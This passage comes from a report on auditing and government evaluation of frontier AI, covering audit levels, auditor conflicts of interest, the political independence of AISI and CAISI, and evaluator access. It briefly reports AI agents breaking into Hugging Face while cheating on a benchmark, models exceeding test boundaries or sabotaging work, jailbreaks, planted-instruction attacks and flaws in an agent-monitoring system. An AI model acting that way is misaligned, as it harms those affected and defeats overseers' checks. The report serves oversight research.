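| 1. Limited | Several versions of one system, with some safety filters on or off; a few internal documents; interviews with key staff. Usually takes weeks. | Standard tests revealed no dangerous ability, and the company's documents show no glaring gaps | Abilities that need skill to bring out; practices that differ from the documents; deliberate concealment |
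| 2. Moderate | Some of the models' inner workings; samples of test and training logs; records of computing use; full safety arguments; staff in several departments. Takes months. | The company's own tests give the results it reported, and it followed its release rules for this model | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | All models, training data and relevant decisions, with continuous monitoring over several years | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
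| 4. Very high | Everything at level 3, plus tamper-evident records, inspections of hardware and unannounced visits | The company kept to agreed limits even if it tried to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen |

Suppose a company says it has no model more capable than the one on sale. At level 1, the auditor would mostly have to rely on the company's word. At level 2, the auditor could compare the statement with samples of computing records, but a carefully hidden project might go undetected. A level 3 auditor would track the company's computing use continuously and could notice if a large amount was unaccounted for. At level 4, the auditor would also check that nobody had tampered with the chips or the records. The top level uses ideas from arms control, and Brundage and colleagues think it might one day help the United States and China verify an agreement on AI safety.

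They roughly estimate that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the upper levels several million dollars a year. They recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

The rules on independence tighten with each level. Level 1 requires only standard disclosure of conflicts of interest. Level 2 adds waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and requires auditors to have more varied sources of income. From level 3 up, someone other than the company must pay the auditor. At the levels that Brundage and colleagues recommend for now, a developer could therefore still choose and pay its own auditor, the arrangement that produced so many false reports in Gujarat.

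Brundage and colleagues write that letting companies choose their auditors has caused repeated problems elsewhere, and they want progress towards other forms of payment by the end of 2026. Insurers could pay, a regulator could run a common fund, or the whole industry could pay a levy. They agree with the AI Frontiers essay that insurers are promising, but they don't recommend any single model because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

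### Who would gain from an audit market

One objection to the proposal is that some of its authors could profit from it. Of the 48 people who signed *Frontier AI Auditing*, 16 belonged to seven organisations that promote auditing or that test, rate, certify or insure AI products. Five were from AVERI (the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute), three from METR, and two each from Apollo Research, SaferAI and the AI Underwriting Company. Transluce, another AI evaluator, and the product-testing company UL Solutions had one each. None of the 48 listed a frontier developer as an affiliation, although Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) describes the lead author, Miles Brundage, as a former policy researcher at OpenAI.

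Brundage, who co-founded AVERI, writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that it aims to make outside audits of frontier AI "effective and universal". AVERI accepts free use of developers' models but no money from them, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). AllMind's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million and names Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company among its backers. Staff from both backers also co-wrote the paper. The AI Underwriting Company has its own certification for AI agents, so it stands to gain if customers and insurers come to expect audits.

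AVERI also campaigns for laws that would create demand for audits. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI endorsed the Illinois bill that became SB 315. Starting in 2028, the law will require large frontier developers to commission independent audits.

These interests don't explain the whole proposal. Two-thirds of the authors came from outside those seven organisations, many from universities and policy institutes, and METR doesn't charge for its assessments. The proposal also includes measures that auditors might dislike, such as limits on their dependence on large clients and a body that could put them out of business. Strict accreditation could still benefit established evaluators by keeping newcomers out. Authors did not have to endorse every claim in the paper, so their names are weak evidence either of a shared commercial motive or of agreement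 that audits should be mainly private.

The paper's staffing estimates weaken part of the case against relying on governments. In late 2025, METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo had fewer, while AISI had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. At least one government had built a larger specialist team than either of these leading private evaluators. CAISI had far fewer resources, which fits the paper's claim that most governments struggle to build such teams. The argument about concentrated power doesn't depend on staff numbers. AISI takes no fees from the developers it tests, but ministers control its budget, and its staff work for a government that also makes AI policy.

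## Independence from politics: how public evaluators are governed

A public evaluator has no clients to please, but politicians set its budget and give it orders, and they may care how a test turns out. A government might want its own country's models to outperform a rival country's, or want evidence against a company it has quarrelled with.

Governments can influence an evaluator in five main ways. Ministers can reshape or close a body that has no statute of its own. They can also set its budget, choose and dismiss its head, write its mandate, and decide what it may publish. People outside government are much less likely to hear about a withheld report than about a director's dismissal, which makes the news.

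### Legal basis, money and staff

Neither AISI nor CAISI has a statute of its own. AISI is a directorate, a division of a government department. It moved to the Cabinet Office in July 2026 without an Act of Parliament, and a later prime minister could merge or close it without one. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI would need legislation to compel companies to share models, but ministers could widen its remit by a political decision alone.

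CAISI, a unit of NIST, is no more secure. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (March 2025) described the American institute as temporary and urged Congress to make it permanent and staff it with nonpartisan, well-paid experts. Congress didn't act, and that June the Commerce Secretary renamed the institute CAISI and changed its mandate on his own authority.

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it had in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That is about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, from November 2026, a wider gap than in Transformer's estimate. AISI also has more than three times as many staff.

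A government can weaken an evaluator whose findings it dislikes without censoring it, by holding its budget flat while models become harder and more expensive to test. CAISI's budget has stayed at $10 million, but there is no sign that dislike of its findings is the reason. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that the centre could use more money, partly because the experts it needs can easily earn more in the private sector.

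### Hiring and firing

British ministers chose AISI's first chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, but they do not personally hire or dismiss the rest of its staff, who are civil servants. By law, the civil service normally recruits on merit and must be impartial.

CAISI's directors have had much less job security. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, weeks after President Trump took office, according to CNA's *US AI Safety Institute director leaves role*. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director in April 2026 and left within days. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* cites a Washington Post report that the White House demanded his resignation after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. Some officials thought the administration's feud with the company was the reason, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times'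 *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months, and the administration gave no reason, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has filled in since.

Burns's role raised a reasonable objection, because he would have overseen tests of models made by Anthropic, his former employer, but a rule barring him from work on those models would have resolved this. The way he lost the job gave his successors reason to think they could lose it just as quickly if the White House had a dispute with a company.

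### New mandates in 2025

In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute and narrowed its work. The 2023 founding paper had listed bias among the effects on society that the institute would test. The government now said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech and would give priority to national security and crime.

The American mandate changed more. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in June, according to Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*. CAISI would compare American AI with that of "adversaries", study the risks of using foreign systems, and represent American interests abroad. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America’s Most Vulnerable*, quotes its instructions to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation"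 of American technology abroad and ensure that the United States dominates international AI standards. Oduro, of the research institute Data & Society, objects that a role as industry's main contact in government replaced the old institute's collaboration with universities and civil society.

Capacity Media also cites an earlier Wired report that the institute's managers had told staff to prioritize reducing "ideological bias" in models. In July, Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results.

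Britain's change affected which questions its institute would ask. The American change also gave the evaluator a stake in the results, since the same office now had to both measure and promote American AI. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, grants that CAISI's security testing may be rigorous but says it isn't independent of industry.

### The White House takes a larger hand

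In about April 2026, Lutnick invited two White House officials, Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to manage CAISI jointly with his department, according to an October CNA article based on a report by the news website The Information. By October, the White House was planning to bring in three of CAISI's senior officials, who would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. In November, two former government officials told AP that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

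Officials also restricted what CAISI published. In June, Cairncross and others told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out a new executive order on model testing, according to Hindustan Times. The White House had already made CAISI take down an announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's AI company. CAISI continued testing for the government.

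The ban had exceptions, since CAISI published assessments of two Chinese models in July. By August, Congress was asking why the reports had stopped. In 2024, by contrast, the institute had published its pre-release tests of two American models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. It reported that publicly known tricks got past Claude's safeguards. If officials allow reports on foreign models but hold back those on American ones, readers will get a distorted picture even if every published figure is correct.

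The administration cites a need for better coordination. A White House official told The Information that problems working with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI. By then, the Commerce Department, the cyber director and the intelligence agencies were all involved in model testing, and in October Trump put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of coordinating AI policy. There can also be security reasons for holding back a report, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help an attacker.

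Critics told AP that the White House might be politicising decisions on matters as serious as bioweapons, and that officials might alter or tone down findings to suit the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, argued that treating model safety as a national security matter favours secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. AP doesn't report any case of officials changing a result, but outsiders can't check for changes because they can't read the reports.

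CAISI also has political support from OpenAI, which lobbied officials to preserve CAISI's powers and publicly called for it to get more money and responsibility. OpenAI may well prefer a technically skilled tester to an intelligence agency that could delay its releases. But an evaluator that needs a developer's help to survive politically has a reason to keep that developer happy, even if it takes none of the developer's money.

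### Testing the rival's models

CAISI's reports on Chinese models are a good test of how much these pressures matter, because the government told CAISI to evaluate a rival country's AI and CAISI found that the rival was behind.

For the first report, in September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. With a common jailbreak, a trick for getting past safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models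 to follow hostile instructions planted in their work.

Lutnick said in the announcement that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Republican congressman Darin LaHood hoped the report would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

*The Demonization of DeepSeek*, by Hartford, calls CAISI's report on DeepSeek a political hit piece. Hartford builds uncensored open models and so has a stake in the argument, but some of the objections are strong. CAISI measured how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives and ran no equivalent test for American ones. Its warnings also did not clearly distinguish DeepSeek's own app, which sends users' data to China, from a downloaded copy of the model, which sends nothing. Other objections are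 weaker. Hartford says that CAISI left out other open models, but the comparison included OpenAI's gpt-oss, which anyone can download. Hartford also complains that nobody can check the secret benchmarks, which is true, but secrecy also stops developers from training their models on the answers.

CAISI explained its methods better in later reports. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks and concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier, though its scores were much closer to those of the leading American models in some subjects than in others. CAISI (2026) says it chose the benchmarks before seeing any results. It also reran one of DeepSeek's own tests and got a matching score, which makes it unlikely that a faulty set-up lowered the model's scores.

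| Benchmark | Subject | Are the questions public? | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | Yes | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from a sample) |
| PortBench | Rewriting software in another language | No | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | No | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | Yes | 81% | 79% | 74% |
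| FrontierScience | Science | Yes | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | Yes | 96% | 95% | 96% |

CAISI combined such scores into a single number using item response theory, a method from school testing. Each model gets an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, chosen to best fit all the results. The model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), which is 50% when ability equals difficulty and rises with ability. CAISI then scales ability so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI measured the lag by finding the earlier American model closest to DeepSeek's level, which was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier.

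The lag CAISI measured depends heavily on which tests it includes. CAISI gives equal weight to five subjects, and in this evaluation hacking and abstract reasoning had only one test each. Those two tests and PortBench showed the widest gaps, and together they carry about half of the weight. The lag would have been shorter with more weight on mathematics and science. Secret questions can't explain all of the lag, because the widest gap was on the public hacking puzzles.

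### Can anyone check the result?

Outsiders can repeat part of the work. Anyone with enough computing power can download DeepSeek V4 and run it on the public benchmarks. But they can't run PortBench, and they would struggle to repeat the tests of the American models. In its July report on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, CAISI measured the American models' abilities with some of their safeguards switched off, and the public can't buy those versions.

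Other evaluators who have measured the gap agree that Chinese models are behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2's overall ability was similar to that of an American model released six months earlier, and its hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also found that GLM-5.2 performed similarly to Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, but was nearly seven months behind on long simulated attacks. Epoch AI found that the best downloadable models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months in 2026, though this isn't quite the same as the gap between China and the United States.

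Estimates of the size of the gap vary more. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the analyst scaling01 (2026), estimated that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index but less than two months behind on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which gives more weight to everyday agent and coding work. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* used the Artificial Analysis index to dispute CAISI's account of a widening gap, and suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda. CAISI's estimate of eight months is at the high end, though the estimates cover different models and skills.

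CAISI has also published favorable results for Chinese models, which an agency trying to flatter American companies would have reason to leave out. It found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than a comparable American model on five of the seven benchmarks where it could compare costs. In December 2025, it reported that an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, scored 93.1% on one mathematics test, compared with 91.8% for GPT-5. None of the publicly known attacks that CAISI tried hijacked GLM-5.2, although the model helped with every hacking task in one test.

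One of the reports, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. The report warns that its overall estimate for Kimi K3 rests on one benchmark and that the simulated network had no defenders. A second government's involvement makes manipulation less likely, but because the two institutes worked together, they would probably have made the same mistakes.

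The evidence suggests that CAISI's testers did honest work and that politics mostly affected what they were assigned and how the results were presented. Their superiors chose whose models they would publicly examine, told them to look for Chinese propaganda, and then described the results in far stronger terms than the testers had. It is reasonable to rely on CAISI's published scores, but the conclusions that ministers and legislators draw from them warrant more caution.

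### How other watchdogs keep their distance

Governments have made investigators independent before. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents, began as part of the Department of Transportation. Congress separated it in 1974, reasoning that an investigator may have to criticise the department's rules and officials. The board can't issue rules, but the department must respond to its recommendations within 90 days.

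Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) forecasts the public finances, a job the Treasury used to do itself. A 2011 Act gives the OBR complete discretion over how it does this, as long as it is objective, transparent and impartial. The chancellor, who runs the Treasury, needs the consent of a committee of MPs to appoint or dismiss the OBR's chair.

| | AISI | CAISI | NTSB | OBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
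| Own statute | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Budget | Ministers allocate it | $10 million a year within the Commerce Department | The board sends its request to Congress and the president at the same time | The Treasury sets and publishes it several years ahead |
| Protection for leaders | Civil service rules for officials | None in practice | Five-year terms; by law the president needs a reason to remove a member | Dismissal needs MPs' consent |
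| Duty to publish | None in law | None in law | Reports on the accidents it investigates | At least two forecasts a year |
| Right to information | None over developers | None over developers | Can demand evidence by subpoena | Government information it reasonably needs |

These protections can fail. In May 2025 Trump dismissed Alvin Brown, a member of the NTSB, before his term was over. That August he dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the Senate-confirmed head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, who had a four-year term, hours after weak employment figures came out. But the bureau kept publishing its figures. These normally come out on dates announced long in advance, so any government that held one back would have had to explain why. CAISI has no such timetable, so it could stop publishing reports without missing a deadline.

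In September 2022 the law allowed the chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, to announce large tax cuts without asking the OBR for a forecast, although it had offered one. Investors then sold British government bonds heavily. Since 2024 the law has required the OBR to publish its own assessment if a government announces measures on that scale without a forecast. An AI evaluator with a similar duty could report on a major new model even if ministers preferred to say nothing.

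### The case for staying close

An evaluator near the centre of government can warn ministers within hours, who are more likely to listen to people they know. It can also work with secret information. CAISI's agreements with developers allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part. Some people told AP that moving closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money.

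Independence from politics can also reduce an evaluator's influence. When the White House started Gold Eagle, a programme for handling software vulnerabilities found with AI, it included the Commerce Department but left out CAISI, as NDTV noted. A more independent CAISI might have had even less influence. NIST has also built a good reputation as a tester without a separate statute for each project. Brookings points to NIST's rankings of facial recognition software, published since 2017. However, presidents seldom have a stake in those rankings.

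Both countries have considered establishing their institutes by law. In November 2024 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a planned AI bill would turn AISI into an arm's-length body, but the government never introduced it. In the United States, a House committee has unanimously backed a bill, H.R. 9363, that would write CAISI into law with $20 million a year. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million. A statute would make CAISI harder to abolish, but a commerce secretary could still dismiss its director or shelve a report unless the law also restricted those powers.

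An evaluator can work with ministers and still be free to publish its findings. Before each Budget, the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility spends weeks working with Treasury officials and sees unannounced tax plans. It then publishes its forecast on Budget day, whether or not the chancellor likes the numbers.

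## Access to models: what evaluators may see, and who can take it away

Unlike the Office for Budget Responsibility, AISI and CAISI have no legal right to the information they need. They see what a company agrees to show them, and in 2026 the White House also began to influence what a foreign evaluator could see.

### What each kind of access can show

Outside access to a frontier model ranges from the product that customers use to a desk in the developer's office.

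| Access | What an evaluator can find out | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Whether the product refuses dangerous requests, and whether known tricks get past its safeguards | What the model could do without its safeguards; anything about unreleased models |
| A version with safeguards removed | The most dangerous things the testers can get the model to do | How well the safeguards protect the public |
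| Raw reasoning, the text a model writes while working towards an answer | Whether the model noticed that it was in a test, or failed a task on purpose | Influences on the answer that the model did not write down |
| Training information | Whether training rewarded bad behavior by accident, or included the test questions | How the model behaves in situations that the records don't cover |
| Weights, the numbers a model learns in training | What a thief could do by retraining a stolen copy; what happens inside the model as it works | How the company guards and uses the model |
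| Staff and documents | Whether the company followed its own rules, and what worries its engineers | Anything the company left out of the files, and the views of staff it kept out of the interviews |

An evaluator usually needs several of these at once. If the public model refuses 100 requests to break into a simulated network, the evaluator learns that the safeguards held, but not how good the model is at hacking. If a version without safeguards then breaks in easily, the public's safety depends on the safeguards alone. In August, OpenAI (2026) warned against treating tests with lowered safeguards as evidence of how the public product behaves, after two outside testers reported that models had acted beyond the intended boundaries of their tests. Evaluators who want a version with fewer safeguards therefore also need to be able to contain it.

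For its June test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had remote access to the final model and a "railfree" version, but did not hold the weights. It also received the raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire about OpenAI's own practices. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published report because METR had seen sensitive information.

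Developers can avoid the problem of outdated copies by also supplying a later one. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that outside testers of its o3 model had received early copies as well as the final candidates for launch. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an older warning about GPT-4 from the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. The centre said it would have needed to test the final version and fine-tune it to judge the model's dangerous abilities reliably. Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on chosen examples, can bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss.

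Evaluators can also see material in documents that is withheld from the public. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted version of its report on the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 sabotaging the company's work. METR (2026) could therefore assess whether the redactions were justified, which readers of the public version could not do.

Too little time can undo the benefit of good access. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR and Redwood Research investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three investigators initially had two days on site and eventually had six. They had so much material to read that they left much of the analysis to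 AI agents, whose judgement they rated as significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

Short tests also miss rare behavior. Suppose a model sabotages one task in 1,000. An evaluator with time for 300 tasks has a 74% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and would need about 3,000 tasks for a 95% chance of catching the model. Running that many may be easy with short questions but not with simulated attacks that take hours each. A time limit weakens a pass as evidence much more than it weakens a failure, because a flaw found in two days is still real.

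### Agreements that nobody can enforce

CAISI gets its access through memoranda of understanding. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones in August 2024, when CAISI was still called the U.S. AI Safety Institute. Jackson (2024) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that they are not legally binding. They let the institute test new models before and after release and suggest safety improvements, and it planned to work with its British counterpart on those suggestions. The British institute had already tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and shared the results with the American one, according to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*.

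In May 2026 CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk reports that CAISI had by then renegotiated its first two agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* describes those priorities as the Commerce Secretary's directives and the president's AI Action Plan.

The 2026 agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where evaluators can compare a model's answers with secret information about weapons or foreign hacking methods. But a company or a rival evaluator may then be unable to check the result.

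CAISI's access depends on the project. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes giving CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. CAISI used the early access to learn how the system worked and later attacked the released version. AISI also relies on voluntary agreements.

A developer that stopped cooperating would break no law, but it would lose free testing by skilled people and probably some goodwill in government. These incentives have led developers to let both institutes test many models. But they are weakest when a company most wants to keep a result quiet, such as just before a launch, when a rival is about to release its model first.

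### The order of 2 June 2026

President Trump's executive order on AI security gave the American government a more formal way to access unreleased models, but put intelligence and defence agencies in charge of it. The White House had planned to sign a nearly identical order in May but cancelled the ceremony after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks lobbied against the draft, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

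Agencies led by the Treasury, the Department of War, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency had 60 days to design classified tests of models' hacking abilities and set a threshold. The NSA's director then decides whether a model exceeds the threshold and counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whereas the May draft had allowed up to 90 days.

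None of this is compulsory, and the order states that it must not be read as requiring a licence, a permit or clearance before release. Senator Bernie Sanders said the order did almost nothing to protect Americans. The National Law Review notes that NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consultative role, although it has traditionally written the government's AI benchmarks. Because the tests are classified, outsiders can't tell whether the threshold is sensible or whether the NSA applies it evenly.

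Events that month cast doubt on the word "voluntary". On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic said this forced it to withdraw both models from everyone. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable's safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). On 26 June the government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos, and four days later it lifted the controls.

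Also on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6, but only to customers the government had approved one by one (The Korea Times, *US allows limited access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not quite optimal. The government had used export controls, which are separate from the order. A developer deciding whether to volunteer a model for testing knows that the same government can stop its sales. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had already called the order's voluntarism a fiction.

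### Britain loses access, and gets it back

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to AISI, though American bodies had received it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* reports that this was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Anthropic said in its announcement that only a set of US organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access.

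AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, explained the gap in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and trade. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear nobody outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. He added that AISI talked to Anthropic and other companies every day, and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models. The official also gave the reason "Because they're American companies" and said the policy applied to every new frontier model.

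A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, but the government avoided a public quarrel. Officials played down the effect, and the government said in a statement carried by Business Standard that AISI "continues to work closely with the US government" and with both companies. It added that the risks cross borders and that no country can deal with them alone. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had spent that week at the United Nations proposing AISI for a leading role in AI safety worldwide.

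The White House reversed its position about 17 days after Politico's report, following lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. But Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 since 1 September, so the disruption lasted closer to six weeks. When Narayan confirmed the new tests on 12 October, the model he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so that example alone did not show that AISI had regained the access it had lost. Narayan also said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express.

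Washington's reason has some merit. If a new model can find unknown flaws in government networks, officials will want to fix them before more people can use it. The order of 2 June also puts the US government first and trusted partners second. But a delay has a downside for Americans too, since AISI has found weaknesses in American models' safeguards that the developers then fixed. The official's claim that the policy is consistent also seems to conflict with AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra, unless American officials had tested that model first.

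AISI had the money, the staff and friendly relations with Anthropic, but lost access because Washington objected. Nothing in these accounts suggests that Washington was punishing AISI for a harsh finding, which makes the case more troubling for anyone who hopes that good work will secure access. AISI now has reason to stay on good terms with the White House as well as the developers, and readers of a mild AISI report can't be sure that this didn't influence it.

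A British law requiring access could stop a developer from choosing to refuse it. But if the US government banned the export of a model, the developer would have to break one country's law or stay out of Britain. The United States is in a stronger position because the leading Western developers are based there.

### Employee-like access

On 12 September 2026, while AISI was waiting for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier company to embed outside evaluators, with far deeper access than a pre-release test gives. They would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product. Anthropic would embed evaluators at once and give them desks, badges and company laptops, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.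 Altman quickly made the same promise for OpenAI.

Anthropic announced its terms in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic fears evaluators, who may also work for its rivals, could leak the architecture, but it will generally try to share it when the need is great enough. METR's other researchers can't see the team's work, even if they work with Anthropic on different projects.

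OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors, each with a separate task.

| Company | Evaluator | Task | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices; six staff | No veto. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to them in public |
| Anthropic | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
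| Anthropic | Faculty, Accenture's AI business | Evaluations and attacks on safeguards | At an early stage, with narrower rights than METR's |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice; six staff for four months | Two reports. OpenAI can ask to remove confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward | OpenAI can redact confidential material |
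| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behavior; six weeks | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| OpenAI | Goodfire, which studies models' inner workings | Monitoring training runs and finding faults | Written mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes much closer to the September promise. At OpenAI, Apollo must involve the company before having substantive conversations with employees who haven't been approved. Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale told Boise State Public Radio that none of the four assessors can read internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Von Arx values talking to employees because they can tell an evaluator what it has missed. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI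 formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, the task Amodei had put first. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise". Korbak had been the technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, so his dismissal may make other employees more cautious with outsiders, whatever OpenAI's reasons.

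OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. A narrow task might also produce more than a vague instruction to look around. Apollo will investigate four specific claims, such as whether models have tried to undermine OpenAI during internal use, and readers will be able to see which ones it could not settle.

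Most of what the public can read so far comes from earlier arrangements. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI to test its system for monitoring AI agents, and they found several vulnerabilities. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not disclose what it had removed. The evaluators expect more openness next time. METR has promised to describe the limits on its access in its report on Anthropic. Apollo's four months at OpenAI run until about March 2027.

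### Does closeness cost independence?

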